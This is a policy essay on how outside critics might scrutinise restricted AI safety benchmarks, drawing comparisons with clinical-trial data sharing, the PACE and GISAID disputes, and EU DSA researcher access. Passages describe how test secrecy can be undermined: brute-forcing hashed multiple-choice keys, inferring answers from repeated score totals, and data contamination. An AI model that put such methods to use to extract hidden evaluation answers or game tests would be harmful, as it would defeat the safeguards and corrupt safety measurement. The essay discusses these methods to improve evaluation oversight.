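The pilot tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts from the AILuminate safety test and on a private set from Singapore's AI safety institute about harmful content in that country. An earlier trial with Anthropic and Britain's institute had used only a small, old model and five rows of data. The protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturers not colluding to break it. Google provided both the model and the cloud in this pilot, so the test owners relied mainly on the chip manufacturers.

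The pilot protected the tests from a developer and gave outside critics nothing to read or run. To let a critic use a test, the owner would put it in the enclave, let the critic write a program using mock questions, and approve the program after checking that it returned only totals. The owner could still refuse, but the critic could contest a refusal more easily, because outsiders can read a short program and tell whether it could leak anything more easily than they can judge whether a stranger is trustworthy.

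Totals can leak information too. If a critic counts how many of her answers match the key, changes one answer and counts again, she learns whether that answer was right. The owner of a hazardous test would have to limit how many times she could repeat this.

This method is good at finding faults that the critic has already thought of. A few lines of code would find the longest-answer shortcut, but no program that counts matches would detect that oganesson is a silly answer to a question about gases. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) describe a similar limit with training data in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. They write that asking whether a dataset contains a particular item can reveal a copyright violation, but is probably not enough for a broad search for harmful content.

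The critic could get some of that broader search by having an AI model read the questions inside the enclave and return only the question numbers it flagged as suspicious. Gema and colleagues found in 2024 that fixing MMLU automatically was hard, but today's models are far more capable. Someone with access would still have to check the flagged questions.

### Hiding only the answers

*Hashing* turns a piece of text into a string of characters that nobody can feasibly turn back. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposes using it to publish a test's questions while hiding the answers. Experts write questions, answer their own and one another's, and hash all the answers. An auditor, who never sees an answer in plain text, discards questions that too few experts answered or on which their hashes disagree, and publishes the rest. Anyone can then hash a model's answer and see whether it matches.

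Bricman worried that an ordinary answer key about bioterrorism would serve as a public FAQ on the subject. With a hashed key, a critic could read every question, score any model herself, and check whether her own answer matched the key. If it didn't, she wouldn't know whether the key was wrong or the answer was just spelled differently. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, so the method suits the name of a chemical but not an explanation of why an experiment failed.

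Hashing also fails to protect multiple-choice answers, because an attacker can try every option. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow method that takes about a minute per hash on one core of an ordinary 2023 processor. At that speed, trying all four options for each of WMDP-Bio's 1,273 questions would take about three and a half days. Because the questions are public, a developer could also look up the answers and train on them. Hashed keys therefore reduce the information hazard but do little about contamination.

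### Someone else to read it

The remaining substitute is an approved auditor who reads the test on the critic's behalf, like the cleared virologist who checked 14 questions for the invented reporter. How well this works depends largely on who instructs the auditor. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* quotes Anthropic describing one piece of evidence about its Claude Mythos Preview model as the most direct it had and also the piece "we are least able to substantiate publicly". Anthropic said it had given external reviewers more detail. Those reviewers may well have been thorough, but a critic who wanted them to look into a particular doubt had no obvious way to ask.

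| Substitute | Checking an answer | Judging whether the test measures real danger | Re-scoring results | Detecting contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random public sample | For those questions only | Partly | No | Yes, if the owner also reports scores on the private part |
| Sanitised release | Rarely | Partly, from the methods and the numbers | Yes, with results for each question | Rarely |
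| Critic's program on the owner's machine | Only if she knows what to look for | Finds shortcuts, but not pointless questions | Yes | Sometimes, if the model is there too |
| Hashed answer key | Yes, if the answer is short and exact | Yes, as she can read every question | Yes, if she has the models' answers | No |
| Approved auditor | Yes | Yes, if the auditor takes her doubts seriously | Yes | Sometimes |

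Even a critic with the whole test would find contamination hard to prove. Bucknall and colleagues point out that measuring the overlap between a test and a model's training data requires both, and developers usually don't share the training data. The MMLU audit found one possible sign of contamination that can be checked with only the test and the model's answers. Some models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty law and logic questions as on sound ones. A model that reproduces a wrong answer may well have memorised it. An auditor could look for the same pattern in a restricted test after finding its mistakes.

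The auditor comes closest to covering all four tasks, but everyone else then relies on one person's judgement. Experts disagreed about nearly a fifth of the answers they checked in Humanity's Last Exam, so a second auditor would be worth paying for when a conclusion depends on a few questions. For much of the other work, an owner could publish the lengths of the answer options and the results for each question now, without giving anyone access to the restricted data.

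### Judging Claude Mythos from public evidence

A review of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview is a good test of how much an outside critic can find out. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations in April 2026 and described it as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests of computer-security skill into one index to test whether they were right.

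The review found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, mostly in exploiting known flaws, though the 90% range was wide, at three to 13 months. It also cleared up part of the argument by showing that some people had compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, rather than the much stronger version that Anthropic had given to its partners.

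How well Epoch AI could check a score depended on what the test's makers had released:

- It re-scored most models on ExploitBench, a test based on flaws in a web browser's code, from complete records of their attempts. The records for Mythos Preview weren't in the public collection, so it used the figures on the test's website.
- It found that about 5% of the tasks in a test called CyberGym were too vague to complete reliably, and adjusted the maximum score.
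- The makers of ExploitGym told it privately that only 60–70% of their tasks could be solved, so it adjusted that maximum too.
- It had to read some of the UK AI Security Institute's scores off published charts. Mythos Preview had completed one simulated attack in three of ten attempts, but Epoch AI couldn't use the result because the institute hadn't published the average.
- XBOW, a security company with its own private test, had published scores, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm any further details.

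Epoch AI corrected the open tests but had to take the closed ones largely on trust. Test makers also answered its questions, which they might not have done for an unknown freelancer.

Public evidence was much weaker on whether Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its model to look for them, so more spending could explain much of the rise. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program, reported that the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI knew of no public test of flaw-finding that was still hard enough to separate the best models. The nearest equivalent was a test that Anthropic keeps closed. Reading it might have helped critics, but a fairer comparison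 would also need older models to search the same code on the same budget.

New public tests can sometimes make up for closed ones. Anthropic said that no public test of exploitation was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when it released the model. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared over the following month or so, and Epoch AI credits them with making the gap between the models visible. Replacing closed tests is easier in computer security than in virology, because security tests can use old flaws that programmers have already repaired, and viruses can't be repaired in the same way.

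### More readers or more users?

Humanity's Last Exam, WMDP and MMLU are popular as well as open, and their popularity may explain much of the scrutiny they received. FutureHouse found the errors in Humanity's Last Exam because it was using the test to evaluate its own agents. If only a few laboratories used a test, opening it might attract no critics. Even though its data was open, MMLU wasn't systematically audited until about four years after its release, although a few people had pointed out errors earlier.

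The objection is a good reason not to conclude that restricted tests have more errors than open ones, or that people would check every test if all of them were open. It is a less persuasive reason to keep a test secret when many people rely on it. Thousands of people may see a company's score on a restricted test, but they can't look for wrong answers in the test the way FutureHouse did.

To separate the effect of restricted access from that of popularity, researchers could choose an open test and a restricted test with similar subjects, ages and numbers of users, and pay the same experts to check 100 random questions from each. The experts would also find out whether anyone had already reported each fault. If outsiders had reported half the faults in the open test and almost none in the restricted one, popularity couldn't easily explain the difference.

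Openness does have a drawback, because test data can leak into AI models. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models, and another that found that leaks inflate scores more in larger models. If the test is harmless, the damage is the extra work of writing new questions. An owner can avoid most of that work by publishing each test in full when she retires it. Critics would get the data too late to change decisions already made, but in time to judge whether to trust her next test.

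Releasing the data after a test retires doesn't work for hazardous answers, which stay hazardous. Public criticism could even add to the danger, because readers who corrected a faulty answer about making a virus more dangerous would be improving the instructions.

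## How neutral committees and appeals have worked in other fields

Drug companies, social media platforms and the operators of a virus genome database have had to decide which outsiders may read their unpublished data. Some have handed the decision to someone else, and refused applicants have occasionally won on appeal. None of these cases involves restricted AI evaluation data. Sharing most of the data put the privacy of patients or users at risk but would not have helped anyone start an epidemic, so its keepers could accept risks that would be reckless with the answers to an evaluation about pathogens.

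### Outside panels for medical trials

The published report of a drug trial gives averages, while the company keeps a record for each patient. A critic who thinks the averages are misleading needs those records.

Some companies pass requests for clinical trial data to the Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project, whose first two partners were Johnson & Johnson and the medical device maker Medtronic. Applicants submit a research proposal. According to *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*, the rules for handling requests draw on advice from an independent steering committee of leaders in clinical research and biomedical ethics, and on comments from the public and industry. An outside reviewer has less at stake than the company in what an applicant might find, but may still recognise an applicant who is a critic of the company. The keeper of a hazardous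 test could guard against that by having one person check the applicant's identity and security and another judge the project with the name removed.

YODA also limits what the data can be used for. The data statement in *Amivantamab plus lazertinib in osimertinib-relapsed EGFR-mutant advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, a trial of drugs from Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen, rules out requests made for litigation or commercial interests. The statement gives a median response time of 15 days for inquiries.

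ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, which 12 drug companies were using in about 2020, gives the companies more of a say. According to *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis*, the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, checks a proposal first, the trial's sponsors check it next, and an independent panel reviews it last. A sponsor could presumably block a proposal before the panel had read it.

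*Ethics approval in applications for open-access clinical trial data* reports that the site had approved applications from 20 countries, but that doesn't show whether the companies' critics were approved as often as their admirers. It also found that data providers disagree about whether applicants need approval from an ethics board, and that they seldom make their rules clear. YODA's website, for instance, didn't mention ethics approval. The freelance reporter, who has no ethics board, couldn't tell from such a site whether she was eligible.

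At CSL Behring, another drug company, an internal committee evaluates each data request, and an independent review follows if the committee declines it, according to the data statement in *Natural history of preexisting AAV5 antibodies in adults with hemophilia B*. This is close to the easy first step suggested earlier for AI tests, in which owners keep the decision and an outside panel hears appeals. CSL's applicants don't seem to need to appeal, though, since the statement doesn't require them to ask for the review.

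### Study 329

Study 329 tested the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, on young people with depression. A 2001 paper implied that the drug was safe and effective for them. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, documents released in a legal case showed that a medical communications company had produced every draft of the paper, with limited input from the named authors. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the drug's maker, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), accusing it of suppressing and misreporting trial data.

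Critics published a reanalysis of the trial in 2015. GSK kept the files but let the critics use its remote system to read the original case report forms, on which doctors record what happens to each patient. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, they had forms for 34% of the 275 participants. They decided that the original analysis had miscategorized some side effects, for example by recording suicidality as "mood lability", and concluded that the trial had shown neither safety nor efficacy.

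The critics needed the individual forms to see this. A program that returned only totals, one substitute for reading a restricted test, would have counted the cases of mood lability correctly without revealing the problem. AI evaluators make similar judgements when they mark an answer as a refusal or as partial help, so a critic who doubts the marking may need to read the transcripts.

Remote reading suited Study 329 because a stranger who remembers one unnamed patient's symptoms can do little harm with them. Remote reading is less suited to hazardous AI answers, because a reader could do harm with what she remembers. The trial's history also makes YODA's rule against litigation look awkward, because it took a lawsuit to reveal who had written the 2001 paper.

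### A patient against a university

The PACE trial compared treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome in about 640 people. Its reports concluded that graded exercise therapy and cognitive behavioural therapy were moderately effective, and that each led to recovery in over a fifth of patients. Critics attacked its methods. In March 2014 a patient, Alem Matthees, asked Queen Mary University of London (QMUL) for some of the data, which Stevens & Bolton's *Disclosure of clinical trial data ordered* describes as an anonymised spreadsheet with one row per participant. Matthees listed no institution on the paper he later co-wrote, only Perth, Australia. He didn't need an institution to request the data, because anybody can make a request under Britain's Freedom of Information Act.

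QMUL refused to release the PACE trial data, claiming exemptions for research still to be published, personal data, information given in confidence and commercial interests. According to WAMES's *Government orders release of PACE trial data*, researchers also feared that a "vocal minority" of patients would try to identify the participants. In October 2015, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office rejected all four exemptions and gave the university 35 days to release the data (ICO, 2015).

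QMUL appealed to a tribunal. *Tribunal orders release of PACE Trial data* (Eliot Smith, 2016) describes a three-day hearing in April 2016 at which the university had lawyers and called witnesses. The university lost that August by two votes to one, by which time Matthees had waited 29 months. The law firm CMS explains in *University ordered to disclose clinical trial data to a third party* that much depended on whether the data was "sufficiently anonymous", and that the tribunal held that the act did not exempt it.

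He then joined Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues in redoing the analysis with the methods set out in the trial's original protocol. In *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* (2018), they reported low recovery rates that did not differ significantly between the treatments. Three of the trial's authors, Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder, replied in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome* (2019) that the original conclusions were sound. In *Response* (2019), Wilshire and Kindlon attribute the disagreement to different views of what a protocol is for. They regard it as a contract, and say the trial's authors regard it as a preliminary plan that researchers can improve as they go.

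The data could not settle that argument, but they let outsiders calculate how much the protocol changes had mattered. Before, only people with the trial's records could do this.

The university won at least three other disputes over PACE. In 2013, a tribunal let it withhold committee minutes to protect academic freedom, according to ME Association's *‘Academic freedom’ overrides individual concerns in PACE Trial tribunal* (2013). ICO's *Queen Mary University of London* (2015) upheld its refusal, on the ground that the request was "vexatious", to say when the trial's definition of recovery had changed. ICO's *Queen Mary University of London* (2018) upheld another refusal on the same ground, and a tribunal dismissed the appeal. A rule against vexatious requests protects staff from harassment, but it most affects people who keep asking because they don't believe the answers. Outside review is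 the obvious protection for them, and in these cases the reviewers agreed with the university.

The case differs from access to restricted evaluation data in several ways. Data released under the act is in effect available to everyone, so the tribunal had to decide whether the spreadsheet was safe to release to anyone, not whether Matthees was trustworthy. QMUL had argued for "controlled and confidential access", which is roughly what a cautious test maker would offer, but the act does not provide for it. The PACE data also remained useful without the names, whereas an answer key is rarely useful once the hazardous material is removed.

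The stakes were lower too. If identifying one participant would do $20,000 of harm, identifying all 640 would do $12.8 million. Under the invented figures used earlier, an applicant's employer affects the decision only if misuse would do at least $5 billion of harm.

Few test makers would have to answer a request like the one Matthees made, because the act covers only public bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government, but it would probably refuse on national security grounds.

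### Regulators choose the researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act takes the choice of researchers away from the companies. Its Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Vetted researchers can request unpublished data to study "systemic risks", such as illegal content or threats to elections. European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure:

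1. The researcher applies to the regulator in her own EU country or to the one where the platform is based, which is usually Ireland. The platform's regulator makes the decision in either case.
2. That regulator has 80 working days to send the platform a request for the data or tell the researcher why it won't. It can take longer if it explains the delay.
3. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would create significant vulnerabilities. A commercial objection may change how the platform hands over the data, but isn't an automatic reason to refuse.
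4. If the platform dislikes the regulator's answer, it has five working days to propose mediation, at its own expense. The regulator can decline. Mediation lasts at most 40 working days, and the regulator's decision stands if the two sides don't agree.

Only the platform can ask for mediation, though the regulator may invite the researcher to join. If the regulator rejects a researcher, she has to rely on national law. In Ireland, under the Law Reform Commission's updated text of the *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), she has 14 days to request a review in writing and state her grounds.

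The freelance reporter and the unaffiliated researcher from the earlier examples wouldn't get that far, because every applicant must prove affiliation with a research organisation. An appeal can correct a mistake in applying that rule but can't remove it. The hostile professor would meet the rule, and so would a lecturer in Nairobi, since applicants don't have to be based in the EU. The act has looser rules for data that is already public, which researchers at non-profit bodies and associations can also request, according to *Researchers' access to data, pursuant to Article 40*, guidance from Romania's regulator, ANCOM.

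By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications for unpublished data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official quoted in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) said that no researcher had yet obtained access but that regulators were getting closer to granting it. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns's (2026) notes on a 16 September conference talk, reports that there were still no approvals more than ten months after applications opened.

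Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi were on one of the first teams to be turned down. The team, made up of two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities, wanted TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the first day, 28 October 2025, and the Irish regulator rejected them on 19 February. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that the application failed on five of seven counts, including security, independence from commercial interests and the justification for the data requested.

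The applicants also failed the affiliation test, although they worked full time at universities, because their documents were in the wrong language. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, says in its guidance *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that it assesses documents only in English or Irish.

Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this and accept that such sensitive data needs strict safeguards. They now call the procedure "an institutional application with a researcher's face" and advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A freelancer would struggle to do that even if the rules let her apply.

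Article 40 may be closer to AI testing than the other cases are. Bruns notes that ChatGPT now falls under the act, "oddly enough as a search engine". The regulation lists the results of testing new features before release as an example of data that researchers can request. A vetted researcher might therefore ask OpenAI for its tests of how ChatGPT answers questions about elections, although OpenAI could argue that the law covers only the search function. Tests involving questions about weapons would be a harder case, because OpenAI could more plausibly object that sharing them would create a significant vulnerability.

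### Independence by permission

Before Article 40, researchers who wanted a platform's internal data usually needed the company's consent. Meta gave it to a group of academics who studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The project's official observer, journalism professor Michael Wagner, spent more than 500 hours watching meetings and also read emails and drafts. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he stood by his published verdict that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but had "independence by permission" and were not a model for others.

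The academics controlled the study design and the interpretation of the results, and they took no money from Meta. They also stopped the company from issuing its own statement before the papers appeared. Meta paid for the research, kept the raw data, and could veto work on privacy or legal grounds. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views* reports that Wagner thought Meta had mostly kept its promises.

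The academics had trouble seeing some of the limits. One team asked for data on who follows whom and understood Meta to have said no. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, then explained that another team had a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what they knew.

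Article 40 is meant to fix this by requiring platforms to publish catalogues of their data, though Bruns reports that the catalogues are still superficial. The owner of a restricted test could likewise list how many questions, rubrics and transcripts it holds, and on what broad subjects, so that critics know what to ask for.

Meta also guided the order in which the papers came out. The first four were experiments that its researchers had expected to show small effects, and the resulting headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Wagner points out that experiments were also the quickest to analyse and the most likely to get into a leading journal. The participants came from an existing network of academics, whom he says one could regard as "pre-vetted by Meta". They refused company money, which helped their independence, but they could do so only because their universities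 could pay for assistants and a publicist. Researchers in many other countries couldn't have afforded to refuse.

An observer costs much less than a committee, and Wagner's account gives readers information that the papers couldn't. But he had no power to overrule Meta. Some of Meta's control was unavoidable because the experiments changed what people saw on its live platforms. A restricted test, however, is a file that a critic can read without its owner having to run anything.

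### A custodian that withdraws access

GISAID, a non-profit database of virus genomes, writes and enforces its own access rules. It admits named people who accept its terms, whatever their affiliation or scientific credentials. It told the genome-tracking project Nextstrain (2025) that it gives access only to "natural persons, not groups". The BioTIER paper's rule, by contrast, admits organisations but not individuals.

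In March 2023 GISAID suspended a group of scientists who had used its data from the Huanan market in Wuhan to show that mammals had been there. GISAID (2023) said in an email that it was investigating complaints that they had broken its terms. Science Chronicle (2025) reports that GISAID lifted the suspensions about a day later. The scientists had already analysed the data and posted their report, so the risk of damage was a weak reason to suspend them before an investigation.

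A longer dispute concerns data feeds, the bulk files that GISAID supplied to a few groups so that they could chart for the public how the Covid virus was evolving. GISAID stopped updating Nextstrain's feed on 1 October 2025. Bedford and Neher (2025), in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses*, say GISAID cited limited resources and the low number of downloads of one package of files. They replied that the package was a by-product and that the feed existed to keep Nextstrain's public charts current. GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's software itself and pass on the results. Nextstrain found this unworkable and wanted to keep its own analyses clearly separate from other people's. By February 2026, Bedford and Neher (2026), in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds*, no longer expected the feed to return.

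GISAID has a serious defence. It explains in *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) that the four people whose feeds it ended kept their ordinary access, and it accuses one of them of passing credentials to others. In a more detailed termination letter to the operator of another dashboard, CoV-Spectrum, GISAID (2025) alleged that the site let anyone anonymously retrieve enough data to reconstruct more than 17 million genomes, and attached worked examples from Australia and Austria. CoV-Spectrum had stated that bulk downloads of sequences were never possible.

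GISAID argues that laboratories share genomes with it because it protects their rights and knows who is accessing the data. This is probably partly right. Bedford and Neher acknowledge that many countries submit mainly to GISAID, which leaves gaps in the open databases. If GISAID had looser access rules, it might have received fewer genomes.

One dashboard developer appealed to GISAID's own Compliance Board and lost. The board's members had also given guidance on the audits that led to the terminations, so it is doubtful whether the appeal counts as review by someone other than the original decision-maker. By 6 November, CoV-Spectrum had gone more than three weeks without an update. The termination letter is dated 14 December, so its data may have stopped well before it received the full reasons.

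None of this proves that GISAID was punishing its critics. An independent panel could have checked the access logs and publicly reported whether the alleged breaches occurred.

A restricted test would give its owner less power of this kind. Nextstrain constantly needed new data, so GISAID could stop Nextstrain's work by not supplying any, while a critic who already has a copy of a test can lose only the updates. GISAID can also admit people freely because it is mainly protecting contributors' rights, whereas a hazardous answer in a restricted test could do harm the first time the wrong person read it.

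### What got critics in

Four features helped critics in these cases, though none was enough alone.

| Feature | Where it helped | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside decides | The Information Commissioner and a tribunal overruled QMUL | European regulators had approved nobody by mid-September 2026 |
| Written reasons | The Dutch team learned that some of its documents were in the wrong language | GISAID gave reasons too, but no outsider tested them |
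| Deadlines | The Dutch team had an answer in about 80 working days | QMUL answered one request after the legal limit of 20 working days, and the Commissioner ordered nothing further |
| Anyone may apply | Matthees needed no institution | The university could still reject a request as vexatious |

Article 40 gives the decision to an outside body but excludes unaffiliated applicants. GISAID is open to almost anyone but has no outside oversight. Matthees could apply, had an outside decision-maker, and won, but the appeal took so long that a similar delay would outlast most AI models. A deadline for the first decision therefore helps applicants little unless the appeal has one too.

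GISAID's registration of named readers would be a sensible model for low-risk test questions if an outside panel heard appeals. Hazardous questions need stricter checks, and for those PACE supports only a narrower conclusion, that unaffiliated people should be allowed to apply. Reviewers could still reject them. Considering an application takes only the time needed to read it and adds no risk of misuse unless the applicant is approved.
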